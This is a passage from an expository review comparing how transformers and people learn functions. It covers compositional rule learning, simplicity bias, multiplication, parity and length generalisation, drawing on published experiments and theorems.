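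The best evidence that the training data mattered comes from a second learner, trained the same way but on functions drawn from the hand-picked prior of Lucas and colleagues. Both learners predicted the curves that 177 people had drawn through scatter plots in an earlier study. The table gives the mean squared difference between the predictions and the drawn curves.

| Training functions | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
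|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude 2 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Hand-picked prior | 0.026 | 0.042 |

The more varied mixture predicted people's answers better than the hand-picked prior did. Lines make up almost 99 per cent of the hand-picked prior, so a stronger preference for lines cannot explain the closer match. Jagadish and colleagues also used language models to predict people's answers directly, but the models' predictions were less accurate than ERMI's. A language model can evidently supply a realistic mixture of functions without responding as people do.

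So a transformer can learn human-like errors from its training functions, without the built-in rule for extending lines that DeLosh and colleagues put into EXAM. This makes it more plausible that people also get their biases from experience, but doesn't prove it, because a different cause could produce the same errors. Claude 2, which generated the data, learned from text that people wrote, so its mixture of functions may reflect what people expect as much as the world itself. Jagadish and colleagues compared the mixture with 60 real data sets and found it similar. But their prompts said that a psychologist wanted to run a function learning experiment, so the model may have written the kind of data such experiments use.

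## Symbolic rules: combining functions and preferring simple ones

The small transformer that Jagadish and colleagues trained learned human expectations about curves from the functions in its training. Training can also teach a transformer to combine rules, which people often do without being taught. For example, someone who can chop vegetables and fry food can work out how to make fries. Rules like these change objects or sort them into groups, so the size of the numbers, which caused most of the trouble with straight lines, doesn't matter.

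### Two machines in a car factory

In *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024) gave people and a transformer the same kind of task. In a cartoon car factory, each function was a machine that could add, remove, repaint or reshape one part of a car. Each machine worked only on certain cars and left the others unchanged.

The order of two machines can therefore matter. Suppose machine A adds an oval window to any car without one, and machine B paints a car's window green. A windowless car that goes through A and then B comes out with a green window. If it goes through B first, B has nothing to paint, and the window that A then adds stays unpainted.

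Linguists distinguish four ways two rules can interact. The table illustrates them with these two machines and a third machine, C, which removes a car's window.

| Interaction | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | The first function makes the second one possible | A then B on a windowless car: green window |
| Counter-feeding | The same functions in reverse, so one comes too early to have any effect | B then A on a windowless car: unpainted window |
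| Bleeding | The first function makes the second one impossible | C then B on a car with a window: no window |
| Counter-bleeding | The same functions in reverse, so both take effect | B then C on a car with a window: no window |

The 117 participants watched nine cars go through each of three machines, then built the output for new cars. With single machines, they were right 95.4 per cent of the time. They then had to predict the output of two machines in a row, without having seen an example of this and without feedback, though the earlier examples stayed on the screen. Their accuracy was 86.8 per cent, ranging from 85.8 to 88.8 per cent across the four interactions. These differences were not significant, although linguists had predicted that some interactions would be harder to learn than others.

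The overall figure could overstate how well people combine functions. In three of the four examples in the table, a person who applied only one of the two machines could still build the right car. For example, applying A alone gives the same unpainted window as B then A. But feeding requires both steps, and people did about as well on it as on the rest.

The most common mistakes were applying only one of the functions or applying them in the wrong order. Some people left the new window unpainted after A and B, while others produced a green window when B came before A. People also sometimes copied the input car unchanged, or made the main change correctly but got another part of the car wrong.

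### How close the transformer came

Zhou and colleagues trained a small transformer from random weights on 50,000 short tasks, called episodes, in which the cars were written as strings of symbols. In each episode, the model saw ten examples of each of two functions, then had to produce the output of each function alone and of both applied in either order. None of the functions from the human experiment appeared in training. But the training did include correct answers for combinations of other functions, so the model had a lot of practice at combining functions.

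The model was 97.9 per cent accurate on new episodes. The comparison with people used four of the eight sets of machines from the human experiment. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' figures for the percentage of correct cars.

| | Overall | Feeding | Counter-feeding | Bleeding | Counter-bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7 | 84.7 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 87.5 |
| Transformer | 81.9 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 88.1 |
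| Fine-tuned on human answers | 83.0 | 73.2 | 87.7 | 80.8 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers and simulated errors | 88.6 | 82.3 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 94.5 |

The transformer scored within four percentage points of people, but well below its 97.9 per cent on what was nominally the same task. Its errors were less like people's, because it sometimes copied the input but rarely applied only one function or reversed the order of the functions.

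To reproduce those errors, the researchers fine-tuned the model on people's answers for the other four sets of machines. They also added 2,000 artificial episodes in which the functions sometimes came in the wrong order. After both changes, the average log-likelihood of the cars that people built rose from −2.82 to −1.60, so the model gave people's answers about 3.4 times as much probability as before. It also became slightly more accurate than the people it was meant to imitate, perhaps because most of the artificial episodes were still correct and served as extra practice. The model can learn to make human errors, but this does not explain why people make them, because the researchers put the errors into its training.

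### Meta-learning for compositionality

The training method comes from *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), which responds to an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and they argued that nothing about neural networks explains why these two abilities should go together.

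Lake and Baroni's method, meta-learning for compositionality, is a form of many-function training in which each episode uses a small invented language instead of a new line. In one language, "wif" means green, "lug" means blue, "fep" makes the colour before it appear three times, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. A learner who has worked out these meanings from examples can translate "wif fep kiki lug" as blue, green, green, green.

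The network receives the examples and the query together. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the average, over all episodes, of

−log P(answer | examples, query)

where P is the probability that the network gives to the target answer. The meanings of the words change from one episode to the next, so it is no use memorising that "wif" is green. The network can reduce its error only by learning to read the meanings from the examples. After training, it has to handle each new language by in-context learning.

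In Lake and Baroni's experiment, 25 people translated 80.7 per cent of the test phrases correctly. A transformer with 1.4 million parameters, trained on 100,000 episodes, translated 82.4 per cent correctly when its answers were sampled according to the probabilities it gave them. The scores were close partly because the training answers included typical human mistakes about as often as people made them. The model from the best of ten training runs made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer.

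### The limits of practice

The method works much less well on tasks that differ from those in training. On two standard benchmarks, Lake and Baroni's models got every item wrong when the answers had to be longer than in training or the sentences had a new structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method succeeds when a new episode resembles those in training, even if its phrases are new.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that the resemblance has to be very close. They tested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained without human mistakes. Every rule in its training produced between two and eight colours. The model could learn a word meaning "repeat n times" for n from 2 to 8, though less well for the larger values. It failed for 9 and for 1, which is the identity function. They then trained a new model without any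 rules of length four, and it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included both three and five.

The model was unreliable even within its training range. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new phrases in Lake and Baroni's test language and tested the model on them with every assignment of words to colours. It translated 51 of the phrases correctly every time and 25 wrongly every time. One colour appeared only on its own in the examples. On one phrase, the model's accuracy was 62 per cent when that colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. The choice of colour should make no difference to a learner that has understood the rule.

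The original test was also easier than it looked. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, ignored the arbitrary names and colours, compared only the rules, and found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. A network could do well on these episodes by recognising the combination and filling in the new words. The car experiment is better in this respect because its test functions were all new to the model, but they still belonged to the same few kinds of change.

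### Is growing up comparable practice?

The people in both experiments had not trained on thousands of practice episodes, but they had spent their lives combining words and actions. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may get better at combining things through practice, and point out that mathematics, logic and programming take years of education. They do not claim that children learn by anything like Lake and Baroni's procedure.

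Some evidence suggests that the ability to combine functions develops with age. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which nine-month-old infants applied only the second of two functions, while children of about three and a half could combine two functions without explicit training. The transformer also mastered counter-feeding first, where the second function alone gives the right answer, and mastered feeding last. The parallel is loose, since almost any learner would find one step easier than two.

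A childhood probably contains more practice at combining things than the model's 50,000 episodes. But the model practised the same kind of task it was tested on, while people's practice came from speech, cooking, games and much else, and the car factory was a new kind of task for them. The experiments therefore support a weak form of architectural generality, in which an ordinary transformer can learn to combine functions if someone designs its training around that skill. They do not show that practice as varied as a child's would be enough for a transformer to learn it.

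Goodale and Mascarenhas observe that a large language model is a more natural test of varied practice, because its training text covers an enormous range of tasks. They note that GPT-4 reached only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is poor evidence about current models. No one has given people the tests that the small transformer failed. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people who had practised "repeat three times" and "repeat five times" would have no difficulty with "repeat four times", which seems likely.

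### How a small transformer combines symbols

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) worked out how a transformer solves a simplified version of the invented-language task. Their model had two layers in each half, and after training on 10,000 episodes it answered 94 per cent of new episodes correctly.

Suppose the prompt gives A = red, B = blue and D = pink, along with one example of a function S: "B S D" becomes pink, blue, pink. The question is "A S B". The network finds the answer in three steps:

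1. It replaces the colours in the example with places. Blue comes from B, which is in first place, and pink comes from D, which is in third place (S itself is in second). The pattern is therefore third, first, third.
2. It assigns the places to the letters in the question. A is first, so "first" now means red, and B is third, so "third" now means blue.
3. It reads out the pattern with the new colours, which gives blue, red, blue.

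Attention carries out all three steps. Some heads label each colour in the example with the position of the letter it came from. Others label each colour's definition with the position of its letter in the question. A final head finds the colour whose position matches the next one in the pattern and copies it to the output.

Tang and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the network's place information for the two letters in the question. The final head's attention moved to the other colour, as they had predicted, and accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent. Shuffling the places at random did not have this systematic effect. The fall in accuracy was only partial because other heads do some of the same work. A second transformer, with more layers, longer outputs and functions of up to five letters, learned a similar circuit.

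The researchers also trained simple probes to identify the function from the network's internal vectors, but they did no better than chance. The network apparently does not store a separate meaning for each function. It treats every function as a rearrangement, which it infers from the example, so the same circuit works for many functions and for any of the familiar letters.

The circuit is still very specialised. When Tang and colleagues wrote the function first, as in "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance. The circuit also applies only one function to new letters. Chaining functions, as in the car factory or in long multiplication, requires more than this, because the second step depends on the result of the first.

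### Short rules and long ones

People also learn some rules more easily than others. The psychologist Jacob Feldman found in 2000 that people have more trouble with rules whose shortest formula, written with "and", "or" and "not", is longer. He measured length by counting how many times the formula mentions a feature. For example, "red and large, or red and not large" can be shortened to "red", so its complexity is 1. "Red and large, or not red and not large" cannot be shortened and mentions a feature four times, so its complexity is 4.

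*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the preference for simple rules emerging during learning. In the experiment, 207 people learned to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. A single feature gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. In the first block, people who saw all the bugs in random order classified the exceptions correctly only 44 per cent of the time. This is worse than guessing, as expected if many were applying the simple rule to the exceptions. By the third of five blocks, 48 per cent of these people were following the simple rule, and 25 per cent had also learned the exceptions.

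When the exceptions came in gradually, 65 per cent of people had learned the full rule by the final test, compared with 44 per cent when the order was random. Rubruck and colleagues gave small feed-forward networks the same sequences of bugs and saw a similar pattern, with 51 and 41 per cent. They had adjusted the networks' learning rate and noise to match human accuracy, which makes the resemblance less surprising. Still, a learner evidently need not be a human or a transformer to have a bias towards simple rules.

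Hong (2025), *Learnability of Autoregressive Transformers*, a University of Washington master's thesis, examined whether transformers trained from scratch also learn short rules faster. Hong used a programming language, RASP-L, whose commands correspond to operations that a transformer can carry out, such as adding two sequences item by item or selecting earlier items that meet a condition. A computer generated every program up to a certain size and kept the shortest one for each distinct task on strings of zeros and ones. Hong measured a task's complexity by depth, the number of commands nested inside one another in its shortest program. Depth ranged from one to seven.

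Of the 1,382 tasks, Hong discarded those with repetitive outputs and kept up to 30 at each depth, 137 in all. Six-layer transformers then learned the tasks from 10,000 sequences each. The measure of difficulty was

C = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N

where Lᵢ is the model's error at training step i and N is the number of steps. A task that the model learns slowly has a larger total.

Hong found no relationship between depth and difficulty, and the total number of arguments in a program made no clear difference either. The kind of operation did matter. The 125 tasks that involved selecting items, which is what attention does, had an average total of 2.83, compared with 1.83 for the 12 tasks that did not.

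This is weak evidence that transformers lack a simplicity bias. The models reached almost perfect accuracy on every task, and Hong acknowledges that the tasks may have been too easy to reveal such a bias. There were also few shallow tasks to compare, since only 23 of the original 1,382 had a depth of three or less.

Another difficulty is that a rule's logical complexity depends heavily on the language used to express it. "Red and large, or not red and not large" means that the two features match. It has a complexity of 4 in Feldman's system, but RASP-L as Hong adapted it has a built-in test of equality. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) make this point in *Cognitive Thermometers* and propose measuring complexity by how easily a machine learns a concept instead. In their review, the two measures often agree, and where they do not, ease of learning seems to explain human concepts better.

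Pretrained language models have more trouble with longer rules. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, 2024) gave an invented word, "bnik", a different numerical meaning in each set of prompts. A prompt might say that there are 15 apples and Alice has 10 of them, so she has "bnik" of the apples. After 20 such examples, half of them negative, the model had to judge a new case. The rule "less than 5" has one operator, and "more than 5 and less than 10" has three. As the number of operators rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90 to 74 per cent for Qwen2-72B and from 83 to 66 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

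The two results are compatible, because Hong trained a new model on each task while Wang and colleagues used prompts, and the two studies measured complexity differently. Training from scratch cannot be the only reason for the difference in results, because Carcassi and Szymanik had already found a simplicity bias in neural networks trained from scratch on Boolean rules, as Wang and colleagues mention.

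A learner may also find long rules harder without preferring short ones when both fit. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested this preference directly by prompting GPT-4 with strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. The simple rule was that the label matched the first digit, and the complex rule was that it matched the majority value among three of the digits. When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4 applied the simple one to new strings. When they fitted only the majority rule, it applied that. This is an inductive bias in the strict sense, of the same kind that leads people to answer 21 in the two-point problem.

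People's preference for simple rules may be stronger than an ideal learner's. According to *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), Bayesian models built from logical operators had long given by far the best account of how people learn such rules. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a neural network that was first trained to imitate such models and then fine-tuned on people's answers. It predicted people's answers to new problems better than any of 21 Bayesian models, and much better than networks given only one of the two kinds of training. Fine-tuning gave the simplest rules, such as "everything belongs" or rules based on a single feature, more influence on its predictions.

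## Multiplication and parity

Long multiplication is a chain of many small steps, and a single wrong carry makes the answer wrong. Schools teach the rule, so nobody has to guess it from examples. In the straight-line tests, the networks received each number as a single quantity, and the difficulty came from its size. In multiplication they receive the numbers digit by digit, and the task gets harder as the number of digits grows. Parity (whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones) also gets harder with length.

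### How well language models multiply

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, reported that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT 55 per cent. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Adding the written steps of each multiplication to its training did not change this, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

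Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match parts of a calculation to parts they have seen before, and that errors build up. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. For n = 100, that is 37 per cent if p is 0.99, but 99 per cent if p is 0.9999. This formula does not account for the possibility that a model corrects its mistakes.

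Later models could multiply much larger numbers. According to AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, struggled only beyond nine digits. sanand0's *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, gives each model seven multiplication problems, five times each. In May 2025 no model tested could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The answer to the nine-digit problem may be in their training text because it is a well-known curiosity, but they also solved the six- and seven-digit problems every time.

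Much of this ability depends on writing out the steps. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that did little or no reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication, where none scored above 60 per cent on the share of digits correct before the first error. Multiplication improved only when models could reason at length, and the reasoning models wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the closed models complied. They also trained small models that receive each number as one token containing its binary digits, and these learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly without written steps.

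Small models from 2026 still do badly when they must answer immediately. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5 per cent of three-digit products right and Google's Gemma 4 E2B only 2.6 per cent. The Qwen model's wrong answers were off by 1.1 per cent on average, so they were usually about the right size but had some wrong digits.

### One product, digit by digit

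Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, worked out why some digits are so much harder than others. One of their examples is 8,331 × 5,015. Number the digits from the right, so that a₀ = 1 and a₃ = 8 in the first number, and b₀ = 5 and b₃ = 5 in the second. At each place k, long multiplication adds the products of all digit pairs whose places sum to k, plus the carry from the place before:

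tₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁, where i + j = k

The answer's digit cₖ is the last digit of tₖ, and the carry rₖ is whatever remains in front of it.

| Place k | Digit products | Total with carry, tₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry rₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
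| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Working from the units digit up, 8,331 × 5,015 gives 41,779,965. The units digit depends on one digit product. The thousands digit depends on ten, four from its own column and six from lower columns through the carry. The leading digit depends on all sixteen, but 8,000 × 5,000 is 40 million, so a rough estimate usually gets it right. The middle digits have no such shortcut. Changing 8,331 to 8,332 makes the answer 41,784,980, so a change in the units digit of one factor alters the thousands and ten-thousands digits of the product.

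Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of four heads on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. The training data contained only problems and answers, with all numbers written units digit first so that carries moved toward the digits still to be written. The model got about 81 per cent of the digits right but fewer than 1 per cent of the complete answers. Counting the units digit as place 0, it learned places 0, 1 and 7 quickly and place 2 later. It never learned places 3 to 6, even though they were by then the only remaining source of error. A 12-layer network stalled in the same way.

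Larger pretrained models do better. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95 per cent accuracy. In *Math is hard*, Marcus remarks that 70 per cent would be great for free throws in basketball but not for multiplication. But people who know the procedure also make mistakes, so an accuracy below 100 per cent doesn't prove that a model lacks it. The pattern of errors is more informative, because a network that gets the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong has found shortcuts for the first and last digits.

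### Two ways to get past the middle digits

The same small network learned to multiply when Bai and colleagues showed it the working and then gradually took the working away. For 8,331 × 5,015, the working consists of the partial products 41,655, 83,310, 0 and 41,655,000, with running sums in between. After each pass through the training data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The network then got 100 per cent of the test products right without writing any steps.

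Its attention patterns show how it did this. In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits at a time and stores information about their product at that position in the sequence. In the second layer, the heads collect the stored products used to compute the next digit. To produce the digit at place 2, for example, they attend to the position of b₀, where the first layer had attended to a₂ and b₀, and to the position of b₂, which covers both a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. They get the products used to compute the carry from other positions. Bai and colleagues describe the result as a tree. The network trained only on answers lacked these connections. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the problem, that network's scores for the middle digits of the answer did not change as they should have.

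The other remedy was an extra training signal. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict tₖ at each place (5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4 in the example). They added the error of these predictions to the usual training error. The network reached 99 per cent accuracy with no written working at any stage. It developed a similar attention tree, and one of its heads also attended to all the necessary digits at once.

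So a two-layer transformer can represent four-digit multiplication, and the failure came from training on answers alone. But both remedies require someone who already knows the procedure, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their extra training signal suits only this task.

In the successful network's final layer, the representations of the even digits formed one pentagon and those of the odd digits formed a parallel one, so parity was a prominent feature. Bolton and colleagues found a possibly related pattern in Qwen3.5-2B. When this model got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the same parity as the correct digit 92.7 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent by chance. The Llama and Gemma models they tested showed no such pattern, so it isn't a general feature of transformers.

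*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the connections between distant digits arise only because the numbers are written in a single line. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network that repeats such local steps needs just 321 parameters. People do something similar when they write numbers in columns. However, the grid gives the network a lot of help, because the designer has chosen a layout that fits the procedure.

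### Why parity is hard to learn

Unlike multiplication, parity requires no digit products or carries. The string 1101 contains three ones, so its parity is odd. Flipping any one of the four bits makes the parity even.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) measures a function's sensitivity by counting how many single-bit flips would change the output, then averaging over all strings of the same length. For 101-bit strings, the average sensitivity is 1 for the function that returns the first bit, about 8 for the one that returns the majority bit, and 101, the maximum, for parity.

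Attention is poorly suited to highly sensitive functions because it averages its inputs. Suppose a head gives equal weight to 100 bits, so that it outputs the fraction of ones. Flipping one bit changes this fraction by 0.01, so later steps would have to output "even" at 0.50, "odd" at 0.51 and "even" at 0.52. With 1,000 bits, the output has to alternate every 0.001. Layer normalisation can magnify these differences, since it divides by a standard deviation that may be tiny, but it then also magnifies any small error in the weights.

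Hahn and Rofin proved that this problem affects every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function, whatever method it uses. Write T(x) for the network's output on the string x, coded as −1 or 1, and T′(x) for its output after a small random change to the weights. If the network is wide enough compared with its depth, then on very long strings

average of (T′(x) − T(x))² ≥ (average sensitivity) / n, approximately

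however small the change was. For parity, the right-hand side is n/n = 1. That is the error of a network that ignores the string and always answers 0. For the first bit and the majority it shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the theorem predicts no difficulty.

The weights that compute parity therefore exist but are isolated. Almost any small change to them makes the answers wrong on long strings, and gradient descent rarely finds them exactly. This also explains why a network that has learned parity on short strings tends to fail on longer ones, where smaller errors in the weights matter.

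Hahn and Rofin then trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Among the runs that succeeded, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the strings got longer, while those for the other functions barely changed. In another experiment, they trained transformers on part of the table for random functions of ten bits and used them to fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. The architecture thus has an inductive bias toward low sensitivity, which helps whenever the true function depends on only a few of its inputs.

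The theorem applies to very long strings and to transformers without a mask on later positions, and it describes the solutions rather than how training proceeds. Still, parity is better evidence of a weakness specific to transformers than the failures on steep lines, where a network without attention did just as badly. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and generalize to longer strings, because they read one bit at a time and only have to remember whether the number of ones so far is even or odd.

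### Short programs and longer inputs

Length generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. Transformers manage it on some tasks and fail completely on others. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed the RASP conjecture to distinguish the two kinds of task. The conjecture uses RASP-L, the language of transformer operations from Hong's thesis. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Its programs can compare positions or move one place along, but they cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a sequence.

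According to the conjecture, a transformer that has mastered its training data will probably handle longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single set of weights must be able to solve the task at every length, the solution must be expressible as a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

In the counting task, a model given 2 and 5 has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this at any length: it looks up the two given numbers and the last number written, stops if the last number equals the second given number, and otherwise writes the next number. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly in sequences of 150. On parity, they did no better than chance on strings only five tokens longer than in training, since the obvious program for parity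 loops through the bits.

Transformers can learn to copy strings longer than those they were trained on when no symbol repeats. In "a c d b", a model that has just written c can find c in the original and write the symbol that follows it. Models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. This method fails on "a b a a b", because b is followed by a in one place and by nothing in another, so the model must keep track of its exact position. With repeated symbols, the models did not generalise to longer strings.

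Zhou and colleagues also ran a test similar to Marcus's with even numbers. A transformer had to output 1 only if all 20 input bits were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a learner could ignore them without making errors. In the test, any 0s appeared only among those five bits, and the transformer was right every time. Checking for a 0 anywhere in the input is a one-line program in RASP-L, while ignoring the last five positions would take a longer one. Marcus's network, by contrast, did not extend the rule to the bit that had been constant in training.

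The conjecture is hard to refute, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and the conjecture leaves open how far a model will generalise. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made it precise in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They consider a learner that sees all inputs up to length n/2 and picks, among the transformers that fit them, one that is close to the simplest by a fixed measure. If the true function belongs to a certain class, then for every large enough n the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs up to length n. Many tasks can be proved to belong to this class using C-RASP, a related language in which programs count symbols and compare the counts. Real training does not follow this procedure, but Huang and colleagues report that the theory predicted both successes and failures in their experiments.

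Later tests mostly agree. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained models on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on up to 500. Average accuracy stayed high for tasks that C-RASP can express and fell steadily with length for the others. The averages include only runs that were perfect at the training lengths, as in the original conjecture. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle represent all the tasks Zhou and colleagues studied, so limits on what they can represent do not explain the differences between tasks.

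*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that models can generalize from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but that accuracy always eventually falls as strings get longer. It also proves that no general method can calculate how long the training strings must be to guarantee success on all longer ones. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still calls C-RASP the most predictive account known, but lists several unsolved problems with it.

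### What written steps change

A chain of thought lets a model compute parity in many easy steps instead of one hard one. For the string 1101, the model can write the parity so far after each bit (odd, even, even, odd). Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so its sensitivity doesn't grow with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin found that solutions with such steps remained robust even at a length of about 300.

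Written steps also widen the range of functions that a transformer can represent. In a single pass, it can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can compute in a fixed number of parallel stages. Parity is in this class, so a transformer can represent it without steps, but steps make it learnable. Evaluating a long nested formula of "and", "or" and "not" is probably outside the class, so a transformer probably needs steps to represent it at all. With enough steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation.

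The format of the steps matters a great deal. Zhou and colleagues labelled each bit with a marker. In the working, they repeated the marker of each 1 and wrote the running parity next to it. All their models trained on up to 40 bits were then perfect on 50 bits. For addition, they used similar markers and wrote the answer from the units digit up. Most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible chains of carries. But working that looks natural to a person made the models worse at finding the most common symbol in a sequence, because no short program produces that working.

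This may be why the written steps that Dziri and colleagues used did not help GPT-3 multiply larger numbers. The usual steps for long multiplication have no markers, so the model has to find each digit by its position.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the theoretical gain remains when a model must learn the steps from short examples and extend them to longer ones. They proved that, with a fixed set of symbols, length generalisation is guaranteed only for problems within TC⁰, even with a chain of thought. The obstacles are copying long strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. If the model has an unlimited supply of markers, one for each place in memory, and records each change along with the old value, the guarantee extends to any computation.

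The experiments by Kraus and colleagues fit the theory. Transformers trained from scratch to write ordinary steps failed on longer instances of parity, formula evaluation and a task that requires tracking the order of shuffled objects. Markers and records of changes improved the results. The same ideas also helped in prompts for pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Another option is to repeat the computation inside the network. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) runs the same layers more times for longer inputs. This improved length generalisation on parity, addition and copying without any written steps.

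### People with and without paper

Dziri and colleagues contrast GPT-4's 59 per cent accuracy with people, who can multiply three-digit numbers once they have learned the rules. But people normally do this on paper. Few could work out 8,331 × 5,015 in their heads, and fewer still could give the answer at once, as models must when they don't write out steps. It is fairer to compare a person with a pencil to a model with a chain of thought, and the best models of 2026 are probably more reliable at multiplication than most people.

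The training also differs. Children are taught the steps of long multiplication, and it is doubtful that anyone could discover the method from a list of 80,800 products. The network trained only on answers failed at a task that people are not given. Paper gives people extra memory, and writing digits in columns also shows which ones belong together, much as the markers do for a transformer.

Unlike multiplication, parity hardly requires paper. Someone with time to read the string digit by digit only has to remember whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and switch at each 1. This method works for strings of any length, and a recurrent network can use it too, but longer strings take longer. A person who had to judge the parity of 50 digits at a glance would be guessing, and a transformer that answers in a single pass is in a similar position.

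## What a failure shows about the architecture

Transformers failed at multiplication and parity for different reasons. A change in training fixed the multiplication failure, but the parity failure comes largely from the architecture itself. Whether a failure is evidence against the architecture's generality therefore depends on its cause, and also on what "general" means.

### Three senses of generality

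In the weakest sense, an architecture is general if, for every function, some setting of its weights computes that function. In a stronger sense, ordinary training must also find those weights, using only inputs and correct outputs and no help designed for that one function. In the strongest sense, training must lead to the generalisation a person would make from the same evidence.

Marcus's network learned to copy numbers when trained on the full set, so it could both represent and learn copying, but when trained only on even numbers it did not generalise as humans do. A two-layer transformer can represent four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training did not find the weights. Naim, Bolte and Asher's proof that a final normalisation limits a single-number readout also covers f(x) = x, so such a model cannot represent copying for every number, whatever its weights.

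### What universality theorems settle

Universality theorems are only about which functions a network can represent. Suppose a network has one input x, and each hidden unit computes max(0, x − cᵢ). Each unit outputs 0 until x reaches cᵢ, then rises with slope 1. A sum of these units with weights wᵢ, plus a constant, is a chain of straight pieces whose slope changes by wᵢ at cᵢ. With enough points cᵢ between 0 and 1 and suitable weights, the chain can follow any continuous curve on that interval as closely as we like.

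But choosing the weights this way requires already knowing the height of the curve at every cᵢ, and a learner has only examples. Beyond the last point, the chain continues as a straight line, whatever the shape of the function there.

The theorems about transformers that write intermediate steps work in a similar way. Any computation can be broken into small steps of reading a symbol, looking up what to do in a finite table, writing a symbol and moving on. A transformer that stores the table in its weights, and can find in its own text the latest symbol written for each place, can carry out any computation if it is allowed to write enough steps. The proof assumes that the right table is already in the weights. Kraus and colleagues showed that much less follows when a model has to learn its steps from short examples.

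Universality can even hinder generalisation. A network that can represent every function can fit any set of examples and still give any answer at all to a new input. Mitchell and Bowers point out that their convolutional network can compute only some of the functions that their fully connected one can. Yet of the two, only the convolutional network copied odd numbers.

### Five explanations and their controls

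A network may fail because of its architecture, its training data, its training objective, the encoding of the numbers or the form of the test. Experimenters can tell these causes apart by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

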